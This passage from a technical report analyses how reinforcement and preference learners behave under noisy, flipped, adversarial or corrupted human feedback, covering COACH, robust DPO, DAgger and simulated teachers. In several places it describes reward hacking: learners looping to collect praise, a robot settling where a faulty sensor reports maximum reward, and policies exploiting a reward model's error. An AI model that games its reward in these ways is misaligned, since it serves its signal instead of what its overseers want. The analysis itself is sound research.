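One remedy is to send the learner back to the start when it reaches the goal, without ending the episode, so that it can keep receiving praise. With this change, success in the maze was about the same at every γ below 1. The far-sighted learners had also learned something about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained learners with γ = 0.99 found another, and none with γ below 0.9 did. But the maze had only 30 cells, so the program could recalculate the value of every cell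 many times per move. Performance fell sharply with a planner that concentrated on nearby cells, as programs for larger tasks usually must.

### TAMER

Setting γ to 0 removes the loops, because the learner then ignores future praise. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which is built on this principle. TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback a person would give for action a in state s. Whenever feedback arrives, TAMER moves its prediction towards that feedback. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the person is silent, it leaves the prediction unchanged, since they may have stopped watching. When decisions come too fast for a person to judge one by one, it divides each piece of feedback among several recent actions.

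The argument for a short-sighted learner is that the person has already looked ahead. Someone who approves a step down from cell 2 knows where the goal is, so the learner doesn't need to add up future rewards to tell that the step was good. Ĥ only has to rank the actions in the same order as the person's feedback, not match it exactly. The disadvantage is that the person has to teach the behaviour state by state, and a learner that has only memorised approved moves has no goal to use in finding a new route when the old one changes.

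TAMER also assumes that feedback for an action settles around a fixed value, although it can follow slow changes. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this assumption fails. They taught a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still until driving forward ranked higher.

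### COACH and the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets feedback as advantage, the amount by which an action beats the learner's current average. Any positive feedback, however small, therefore strengthens the action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* accepts this interpretation for feedback that depends on the learner's current competence, but doesn't extend it to other signals that depend on it.

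COACH has no table of Q-values. Its policy is a formula with adjustable numbers, θ, that determine the probability π(s, a) of each action. After each piece of feedback f it changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is a step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for how often the learner tries each action. Without it, a common action would become more probable just because it receives more feedback.

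The convergence argument uses an established result, the *policy gradient theorem*. It gives the slope of the learner's expected discounted reward, meaning how that reward responds to small changes in θ:

slope = Σ over states of d(s) × Σ over actions of ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the learner visits a state, with later visits discounted. When the learner picks actions with probability π(s, a), the π in COACH's denominator cancels, and the average update in a state is the sum of ∇π(s, a) × f. If f equals Q(s, a) on average, that matches the inner sum. It still matches if f equals the advantage, because subtracting the same amount from every action in a state has no effect: the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0.

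In cell 2, for example, the coin-tossing learner had Q-values of 0.60 for down and 0.15 for up, and advantages of about +0.22 and −0.22. If θ contains one preference score per move, and each move's probability is proportional to e^score, either kind of feedback raises the score for "down" by 0.11α on average.

The updates therefore climb the slope on average, and if the steps shrink suitably, they lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a quite different policy may be better. The proof holds even if f varies randomly, as long as f is correct on average. This condition is hard to meet because the advantage depends on the learner's action probabilities, which MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge a trainer can only estimate by watching the learner.

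### What COACH gets wrong about discounting

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines two kinds of feedback that a trainer might give instead of advantages. Under reward feedback, the trainer reports the immediate reward of each move. Under policy feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 if the move matches it and 0 if it doesn't.

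Immediate rewards do not include what a move leads to later, so the learner has to pass credit back to earlier decisions. COACH does this with an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of the directions ∇π/π for past moves, which is multiplied by a factor λ at each step. Each update multiplies the new feedback by the whole trace. The update contains no discount factor γ, and Shah and colleagues argue that COACH therefore acts as if γ were 1.

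They illustrate this with five states in a row, where the learner starts in the middle. One step right earns 10. One step left earns 4, and a second step left earns 10 more. Going left is therefore worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.3, going left is worth only 7, but a learner that ignores discounting compares 14 with 10 and still goes left.

λ can partly replace the discount, so the example is less damaging to COACH than it looks. If the designer sets λ equal to γ, the trace credits the first step left with 4 + 10γ and COACH chooses correctly. COACH still errs by giving late decisions in an episode the same weight as early ones, whereas the policy gradient theorem gives them less. This error affects the final policy only when states share some of the parameters in θ, so that improving the choices made in one state can worsen those made in another.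 The paper's abstract also faults COACH under advantage feedback, but the paper later accepts that COACH should converge in that case.

### E-COACH and its theorems

Shah and colleagues' variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, lets the trace accumulate without fading and multiplies each update by γ^t, where t counts the moves since the episode began:

trace ← trace + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × γ^t × f × trace

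They show that with reward feedback, E-COACH's updates over a whole episode are, on average, the same as those of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. E-COACH therefore converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead upwards. They add that people rarely give reward feedback, so the theorem may matter little for human trainers.

For policy feedback, the argument is that a learner which always matches the target collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mismatch removes a term, so the target itself is the policy that maximises feedback. A supporting theorem shows that if the learned action probabilities differ from the best ones by δ on average, the shortfall is at most δ times the largest absolute value of any policy. But this theorem assumes that E-COACH gets close to a best policy, and the result for reward feedback guarantees only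 a local optimum or a saddle point.

The proof also assumes that the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … never ends. In the column, a learner in cell 3 that follows the target earns a single 1 before the episode ends, while one that moves up and down forever earns a discounted total of 4.74 at γ = 0.9, so the praise loop is again the better choice. The proof works if the task has no end or if the trainer keeps sending 1s after the learner has reached the goal.

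The theorem for advantage feedback avoids this difficulty. Future advantages average zero by definition under the learner's current policy, so passing them back to earlier decisions through the trace adds random variation but no bias. The average update still follows the correct gradient.

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes for each combination of algorithm and feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER struggled with advantage feedback and failed with reward feedback, as expected, because it doesn't account for future rewards. The test left out the original COACH, so it doesn't show that the new discounting is an improvement. The discounting can also be a problem with a real teacher. At γ = 0.9, feedback on the fiftieth move has about half a percent of the weight of feedback on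 the first, and a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds reaches its fiftieth move in under two seconds.

All of E-COACH's theorems assume a consistent trainer, who sends exactly the specified reward, match or advantage after every move.

### What flipped labels do to the update

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose the correct label y for a move is +1 or −1, and the person reverses it with probability ε. The average label is then

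(1 − ε) × y + ε × (−y) = (1 − 2ε) × y

COACH and E-COACH multiply their updates by the label, so a label error rate of ε scales the average update by 1 − 2ε. If ε is the same everywhere and below 0.5, the average update keeps its direction but is only 40% as long at ε = 0.3 and 10% as long at ε = 0.45. The labels are still +1 or −1, so the scatter of individual updates doesn't shrink with the average. Reaching the same relative accuracy therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 6 times as many at ε = 0.3 and 100 times as many at ε = 0.45. Above 0.5, the average update points the wrong way. Advise can reverse such a teacher's labels if it is given C, but COACH has no setting for this.

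If the flip rate varies between situations, wrong labels can reverse the direction of learning. For example, a driving program might use one number to control how readily it brakes in both fog and clear weather. Correct labels would raise the number by 3 units in fog and lower it by 2 in clear weather, for a net rise of 1. If the person can hardly see in fog and gets 30% of the labels there wrong, the rise from fog shrinks from 3 to 1.2. The number then has a net fall of 0.8, even though the person is right more often than not in both kinds of weather.

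Separate numbers for each state would prevent this interference, but they would not help in a state where the person is usually wrong. There, 1 − 2ε is negative and extra labels do harm, as they do with Advise.

The flip rate can also differ between good and bad moves. A lenient teacher might never mark a good move "wrong" but mark 40% of bad moves "right", so good moves receive +1 on average and bad moves −0.2. An algorithm that compares the two moves within a state still picks the right one. But if an algorithm adds up the labels as reward, a good step up and a bad step back down together earn 0.8, where correct labels would have cancelled, so leniency alone creates a praise loop. Equal flip rates would not create one, because the averages still cancel (at ε = 0.3, for example, they are +0.4 and −0.4).

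If the designer knows the error rates, a correction is available. Code the labels as 1 and 0, let p be the chance that a bad move gets a 1 and q the chance that a good move gets a 0, and replace each label f with

(f − p) / (1 − p − q)

The average is then 1 for good moves and 0 for bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes several similar corrections and treats an automated judge of task completion as a noisy source of right/wrong labels.

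### Newer proofs

Some recent convergence results allow for mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who scores each whole episode from 0 to K − 1. The score is random, but its probabilities follow a fixed formula based on known features of the episode. The learner must also know in advance how its actions affect the task. The researchers prove that the learner's total shortfall over N episodes grows roughly with √N, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The bound contains a factor of e^(8B), where B limits the size of the formula's hidden weights. This factor is already about 3,000 at B = 1. The researchers used a much narrower margin of error in their simulations.

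Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine comparisons with yes-or-no judgements of whether a single run is harmless. They prove that their two algorithms approach the best policy that meets a safety requirement, rather than getting stuck at a local optimum. People may answer wrongly, but the probability of each answer must be a known, increasing function of the true difference in quality. The algorithm averages several people's answers and inverts this function to estimate the difference. This assumption would allow a constant flip rate if the designer knew it, but not one that rises in fog, because the same function has to apply to every run.

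Both results assume a trainer whose mistakes are random and follow a known type of formula, rather than a consistent trainer. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a similar limitation in wider work on noisy rewards, where most methods assume that errors either average zero or stay within known limits, and feedback from real users fits neither assumption.

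## Performance bounds for comparisons and corrections

Comparisons are well suited to proofs about human error because every choice in the Bradley–Terry formula is already partly random. Researchers can add a known rate of mistakes to the formula and calculate how much extra data an algorithm needs to compensate for them.

### From comparisons to a policy

Developers of language models call learning through a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To fit the reward model, the program gives each labelled pair a loss of −ln σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The loss is large when the model scores the recorded loser higher. Training the policy then adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty has a weight β, unrelated to the rationality constant in *B-Pref*. The policy that best balances score and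 penalty has a known form:

π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × e^(R(answer)/β)

If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 1 point higher, its probability rises to 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, inverts this formula to find the reward that any policy implies for each answer. That reward is β × ln(π/π_start) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can put the implied rewards into the loss above and adjust the policy until they fit the labels, without a separate reward model.

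### What uniform flips change

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε. The recorded probability of A winning is q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

As with COACH's updates, flips at a rate below 0.5 keep the direction, here the majority's choice, and shrink only the margin. For a true preference of 90%:

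| Flip rate ε | Recorded preference | Reward gap it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 |

The smaller gaps matter when a policy has to weigh risks. In one example, three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 2 and 5, and people compare each of the better two only with the worst. At ε = 0.25 no recorded preference can exceed 75%, so a reward model fitted without accounting for the flips gives the better outcomes values of 0.80 and 1.08. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes has a true expected reward of 2.5, which is better than a certain 2. Under the reward model, the gamble is worth 0.54 and the certain outcome 0.80, so a policy trained on it wrongly chooses the certain outcome, even though the model ranks the three outcomes correctly.

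### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss so that uniform flips cancel on average. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the reversed one. The new loss needs a value X for when the correct label arrives and a value Y for when the reversed one does, such that

(1 − ε)X + εY = L  and  (1 − ε)Y + εX = L′

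Solving the two equations gives

X = [ (1 − ε)L − εL′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

and Y is the same with L and L′ swapped. The program can't tell which case it is in, but it doesn't need to, because both follow one rule: weight the loss for the recorded label by 1 − ε, subtract ε times the loss for its reverse, and rescale. At ε = 0.25 the rule is 1.5 times the first minus 0.5 times the second.

Conservative DPO, an earlier fix, adds the second loss where robust DPO subtracts it, which shrinks the margin a second time. At ε = 0.25, flips reduce a 90% preference to 70%, and conservative DPO learns it as 60%. Chowdhury and colleagues also object to simply fitting the flipped probability q, because the resulting loss doesn't average out to the clean one. That objection is weaker, since q is the exact probability of the recorded label, and fitting it with the right ε also leads to the right preferences, given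 enough data.

A weakness of robust DPO is that a flexible model can drive the training loss towards minus infinity by memorising every label, including the flipped ones. This happens because robust DPO subtracts the loss for the reverse label, which grows without limit as the policy becomes more certain of the recorded label. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the policy's weights.

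### The bound and its price

With n comparisons and a policy that has d adjustable weights, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the learned policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

Other factors multiply this, but they don't depend on ε. To keep the bound fixed as ε rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 at ε = 0.25 and 25 at ε = 0.4. A project that needs 10,000 clean comparisons would need 40,000 or 250,000 at those values of ε. Flipped labels increase the number of updates COACH needs by the same factor. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, point out that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) matches a known lower bound, so a better loss function could not remove it in general.

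The bound requires a known ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning on held-out data. With an estimate ε̂, robust DPO learns a preference of (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), where q is the recorded preference. For the 90% preference recorded as 70%, the true ε is 0.25. An estimate of 0.1 gives 75%, which is too low. An estimate of 0.3, slightly above the true value, gives 100%, and the learner keeps widening the gap between the two answers until something else stops it.

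It also requires a *log-linear* policy, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^score. A language model fits this description if only its last layer is trained, but ordinary DPO changes the whole network. For general neural networks, the bound on the error in the weights contains a term that does not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

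Lastly, the starting model's answers must vary in every feature that matters. If it never writes short answers, comparisons can't show whether people like them. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to a coverage number κ, which is large when a policy might make heavy use of a feature that rarely appears in the starting model's answers. When the sample covers some features poorly, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound gains a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving that term takes 16 times the data. Zhou and colleagues proved a bound for the same algorithm that shrinks faster, with the square root of n.

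They also found that RLHF and standard DPO need different data coverage. RLHF can plan pessimistically, by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the data. It then needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared against. Standard DPO does not track uncertainty, so its bound requires coverage of every policy it might learn.

For both approaches, the bounds grow exponentially with the range of rewards. When two options differ in reward by 5, nearly all comparisons favor the same one, so they provide little information about whether the difference is 5 or 8.

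### Outliers, adversaries and bad outcomes

Careless labellers and saboteurs don't produce uniform flips. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and a few are arbitrary. Their method, R3M, gives the reward gap in each comparison its own offset and adds a penalty of λ per unit of offset to the training loss. A label that fits the reward model gets an offset of zero. When a label clashes badly with the model, an offset raises the loss less than distorting the rewards would.

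This caps each label's influence on the reward model at λ. Under the ordinary loss, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 5 has an influence of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With λ = 0.6, its influence is 0.6.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where s is the number of outliers, m the number of prompt-and-answer combinations, and n the number of labels. With 400 combinations, up to 400 outliers leave this bound at the same order as for clean data. Those 400 outliers are 4% of 10,000 labels but 0.04% of a million. If outliers make up a fixed share of the labels, the bound no longer shrinks to zero as labels are added.

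The theorem sets the penalty on offsets so that λ equals 1 for each label. Since every label's influence is below 1, the cap has no effect, all the offsets are zero, and R3M gives the same rewards as ordinary fitting. Taken literally, the theorem shows that a few outliers of limited size do little harm to an ordinary reward model. It gives no reason to prefer R3M, so the case for R3M has to rest on experiments. The theorem also covers only the recovery of rewards, in a setting with one decision per episode, and the paper relies on earlier work for the step from rewards to a good policy.

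Zhou and colleagues allow an adversary to inspect the data and rewrite a fixed share of the labels. Part of the error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the rest remains however large n gets. With good coverage, this remaining error is proportional to the share of rewritten labels. Without good coverage, the remaining error in their bound grows with the square root of that share, so rewriting 1% of the labels adds a term proportional to 0.1 rather than 0.01.

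Randomised response protects privacy by flipping each label with a known probability ε, so that no stored label reveals for certain what the person chose. The learner corrects for these flips on average by scaling the labels by 1/(1 − 2ε), much as robust DPO does. If an adversary tampers with the labels before the privacy flips, the flips weaken the effect of the tampering and the scaling restores it to its original size. If the adversary tampers afterwards, the scaling magnifies the effect. At ε = 0.4 the factor is 5, so changing 2% of the labels after the flips raises the error floor as much as changing 10% before them.

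False labels also cost more when only the worst outcomes count. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a learner by its average result over the worst share a of its runs. The learner makes one comparison per run for K runs, and an adversary flips at most F of the answers. The total shortfall is then at most of order

√(K/a) + F/a

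times a factor for the number of features and the shape of the preference curve. If only the worst fifth of runs count, the penalty per flip is five times as large as when all runs count, because the damage may fall entirely within that fifth. The learner must know an upper limit on F. It protects itself by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly explored features, where a single false label has most influence.

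In Ni and Lai's simulations, a learner that ignored the flips sometimes had a smaller shortfall over 6,000 runs than one with this protection. But the unprotected learner's stated margin of error was unreliable. With 80 flips and known effects of each action, the true reward fell outside that margin at some point in all ten trials.

### More people or more training

Some errors depend on how many people judge each comparison, and further training does not remove them. The algorithms by Liu and colleagues, which invert the preference formula to turn votes into reward differences, are an example. If M people judge each pair of runs, the first algorithm's average shortfall after T training steps on runs of length H is at most of order

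1/√T + L × √(ln M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

The first term shrinks with training and the last with longer runs. The middle term, which does not depend on T, comes from estimating a preference from a limited number of votes. L measures how much the inversion magnifies errors in the vote share. Leaving L aside, the middle term is 0.42 for 16 people, 0.25 for 64 and 0.15 for 256, so increasing the number of people sixteenfold reduces it to roughly a third. For it to shrink as fast as the first term, M has to grow slightly faster than T.

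Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world with ten states and four actions. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of simulated judges from 16 to 64, with almost no further gain at 256. Even in a world this small, one training step with 64 judges requires more than 5,000 answers, because the algorithm needs each judge's answers about both helpfulness and harmlessness for every combination of state and action. Their second algorithm can use far fewer answers, but it converges more slowly, and having few judges hurts it more. Like Condorcet's theorem, both guarantees require judges to err independently.

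### What DAgger guarantees

Small errors compound under plain imitation. Suppose a program trained on an expert's driving chooses the wrong action in a fraction e of the situations the expert meets. After one mistake, it may go wrong at every remaining step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that over T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 per step, the total extra penalty can therefore reach about T²e. With T = 100 and e = 0.01, that is 100, the maximum possible for the whole run.

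In their algorithm, DAgger, the program first learns from a recording of the expert. In each later round it drives itself, adds the expert's new labels to the old ones and retrains on everything. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the learned policies has a total cost of at most

expert's cost + u × T × e_N + a constant

Here e_N is the lowest error rate any available policy achieves on all the situations gathered, and u is the most one wrong move can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 2, T = 100 and e_N = 0.01, the extra cost is 2 plus the constant. On a cliff road, where one wrong move can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the improvement over plain imitation disappears.

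The proof treats each round as a test of the current policy on situations that policy produced. Retraining on all past rounds keeps the learner's average error close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do at least as well as the average.

The guarantee assumes the expert's actions are correct. If the expert gets 10% of labels wrong at random, no policy can match more than about 90% of them, and an error rate calculated from those labels suggests ten errors in 100 steps. That is too pessimistic, because a learner that follows the majority label in each situation might make no errors. If the expert's mistakes are systematic, the learner copies them and e_N stays low. The calculation is then too optimistic, because the bound compares the learner only with the expert who made those mistakes.

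DAgger also requires the expert to label any situation the learner reaches. A driver has to say how they would steer a car that is already sliding sideways across the grass, a situation they would have avoided, and has to answer without feeling the car respond. Finding out how well people can do this requires experiments. HG-DAgger lets the expert take the controls, which is more natural, but the expert then supplies no labels while the learner drives alone. The theorem as it stands doesn't cover that arrangement.

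### When observed rewards can be wrong anywhere

Each of these guarantees assumes some link between feedback and what people want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that without such a link, no algorithm can guarantee good performance. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees a possibly corrupted version of it.

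Any such world has a mirror world in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes to match. The learner observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every learner's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half the largest shortfall possible.

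Limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily help the learner. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds where at most two states are corrupt, rewarding states are plentiful, and the learner knows both facts. A learner that reasons correctly from its observations can still settle permanently in a corrupt state. With ten states at risk, it loses 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. It observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that an inflated reading is wrong. Their example is a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

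The proposed remedy is to give the learner feedback about a state while it is in a different one. For example, a supervisor in the office can tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. If at most q states corrupt the feedback received there, the learner can recover a state's true reward by majority vote over feedback from more than 2q states, or from a single state that it knows to be safe. The proof guarantees this in finite time, but its upper bound is about 21 billion steps for a problem with ten states, four actions and journeys of up to five moves.

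The remedy works when errors depend on where the learner is. If the supervisor misjudges showers in general, the feedback contains the same error wherever the learner is, and so does the result of the vote. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling irrational supervisors probably requires different assumptions.

### Separating values from mistakes

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Someone who always moves up from cell 2 of the column may want the goal but be mistaken about where it is, may be perfectly rational and want the dead end, or may want nothing and move up out of habit. Each explanation predicts the same moves. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person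 acts in every state, so further observation adds nothing.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The explanation that people want exactly what they do needs hardly any description beyond the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goals and the competence in an explanation predicts the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. They offer this last claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, and their measure of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

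The problem with opposite goals already appears in the flip model. A person who prefers A with probability p and makes errors at rate ε produces the same labels as one who prefers A with probability 1 − p and makes errors at rate 1 − ε. Robust DPO avoids the problem by assuming that ε is below 0.5. A few questions with known answers could justify that assumption, which comparisons alone could not do however many were collected.

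Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree when judging one another's mistakes. These assumptions can make values identifiable again, but a wrong one can make a learner confident in the wrong values. For instance, a learner that assumes errors are random will treat every systematic mistake as a preference.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

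A reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed average error above zero, there are plausible sets of training data on which a reward model has that error but still leads to a bad policy. This can happen because the error is averaged over the answers in the data, while training the policy pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

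Suppose a starting model gives a worthless answer once in 1,000 responses and otherwise gives answers worth 0.5. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the worthless one a 1. Its average error across the starting model's answers is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises only the score will always give the worthless answer.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps if it is strong enough. The formula for the best policy under the penalty gives the worthless answer a probability of 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at the weaker setting of β = 0.05. Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem can persist under penalties of this kind.

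They also prove that, for a given set of data that covers every possibility, a low enough average error does guarantee a good policy. The required error may be extremely small when some possibilities are rare. The same difficulty appears in the robust DPO bound, where the coverage number is at least 250 for a policy that gives the worthless answer half the time. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the coverage number.

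One way to deal with this is pessimistic planning, which gives lower scores to answers that the data barely cover. Another is to collect new comparisons on the answers the policy currently gives, much as DAgger collects labels in the situations its learner reaches. The worthless answer then appears in the data as soon as the policy starts to favour it, but people have to keep comparing answers throughout training.

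## Experiments with simulated teachers

The bounds above depend on error rates such as C and ε, which are hard to measure in a real person because someone must already know the right answers. A simulated teacher avoids this problem because it is a program that takes the correct answer from a prepared list or the task's true reward, then corrupts it at a rate the researcher chooses. The researcher can change one fault at a time and repeat the same lesson as often as necessary. The first tests of Advise, by Griffith and colleagues, took about 4.8 million training games, more than any person could have supervised.

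### Two small games

The Pac-Man game in these experiments has a 5-by-5 board with two food pellets and one ghost. The learner gains 500 points for eating both pellets and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. The point values are the same in Frogger, where a frog crosses a 4-by-4 board with two cars and two water hazards. A person marked the best move in every state beforehand. The simulated teacher used these marks to label moves. It responded to each move with probability L, and its label was correct with probability C.

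Griffith and colleagues compared four ways of adding this feedback to Bayesian Q-learning. Advise multiplies the learner's policy by the feedback policy. The other three turn each label into points and use an influence setting that rises with every label and then fades. Reward Shaping adds the weighted points to the game's reward. Action Biasing instead adds them to the Q-values, and only when the learner chooses a move. Control Sharing takes the move with the best feedback, with a probability equal to the influence setting (capped at 1), and otherwise follows the Q-values.

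The scores below compare total reward over 300 episodes with that of a learner without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. Zero means the feedback made no difference, and a negative score means it did harm.

| Game and teacher | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, L = 1, C = 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Pac-Man, L = 0.1, C = 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
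| Pac-Man, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Pac-Man, L = 1, C = 0.55 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| Frogger, L = 1, C = 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Frogger, L = 0.1, C = 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Frogger, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Frogger, L = 1, C = 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

(The original table appears to swap the settings of two teachers. The rows above follow the paper's text and figure captions.)

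Advise has the highest score in six of the eight rows. It came third with the moderate teacher in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing did better there because frequent feedback gave the learner an extra push towards the goal. At C = 0.55, Advise avoided harm but gained almost nothing, which matches the earlier arithmetic for such a weak teacher.

Control Sharing did so badly with this teacher because a single label raised its influence setting to 1, which gave the feedback full control of that choice. The setting then took 1,000 steps to fade. Label quality did not affect the setting, so a teacher barely better than chance was choosing most of the moves.

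The comparison somewhat favored Advise, though, because it received the true value of C each time, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect teacher. Griffith and colleagues partly addressed this by trying Action Biasing with labels worth 0, 500 and 1,000 points. With the moderate teacher in Pac-Man, labels worth 1,000 points beat learning alone. At C = 0.55, they did far worse than learning alone, and the best value was zero. With that setting, Action Biasing would have ignored the bad teacher and tied with Advise. Much of Advise's advantage at C = 0.55 therefore came from being given the true value of C, which someone would have to estimate for a real teacher.

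The games also suited Advise because the teacher's errors were independent, its labels always referred to the latest move, and the ten-point penalty on extra optimal moves ensured that each state had one best action. Reward Shaping led to the praise loops described earlier. In Frogger, any label worth more than one point could trap the learner in one. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost approached and drove it away.

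### A wrong estimate of C, and a larger board

Griffith and colleagues' advice to use the closest overestimate of C is based on one test with the moderate teacher (L = 0.5, C = 0.8). They set the estimate Ĉ to 0.55, 0.8 or 1. At 0.55, the learner did hardly better than without a teacher, because it gave each label far too little weight. At 1, it learned faster than with the correct value of 0.8.

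Taken literally, Ĉ = 1 means that the teacher never errs, so the learner always chooses the move with the most net approval. This does little harm in a small game with frequent feedback, because the same states recur and later correct labels outnumber a false one. At C = 0.8, a majority of three labels is right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. The score also counts reward from the first episode onwards, which favours a learner that stops exploring early. If feedback is rare, a false label may go uncorrected for a long time. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can then produce a poor policy, but they didn't test that case.

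They also enlarged Frogger to a 6-by-6 board with four cars, which has 33,360 states. Instead of marking the correct move in each state by hand, they trained Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher for 50,000 episodes, 500 times over, and took the highest-valued move as correct, so "correct" here means only what that training found. With the moderate teacher, Advise still learned faster than the unaided learner. The other three methods made almost no difference because their settings, carried over from the small board, made their influence fade too quickly for such long training. The test is good evidence that Advise needs less retuning when the task grows, but weaker evidence that people could teach such a task, because labeling every state once, at one label every three seconds, would take 28 hours.

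### Scripted faults in comparisons

For preference comparisons, the standard scripted teachers come from *B-Pref*. Lee and colleagues start with a teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and give it one fault at a time:

- a mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers;
- a random teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1;
- a short-sighted teacher gives most weight to the end of each clip;
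- a skipping teacher refuses to answer when both clips are poor;
- a tying teacher calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

The thresholds for skipping and tying rise as the learner improves, which imitates a teacher whose standards grow with the pupil.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both performed fairly well with skips and ties but often did poorly with the mistaken and random teachers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot called Quadruped, skips and ties led to better results than perfect answers. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher must pick a winner even when the difference is tiny, and the reward model treats that choice as a real preference.

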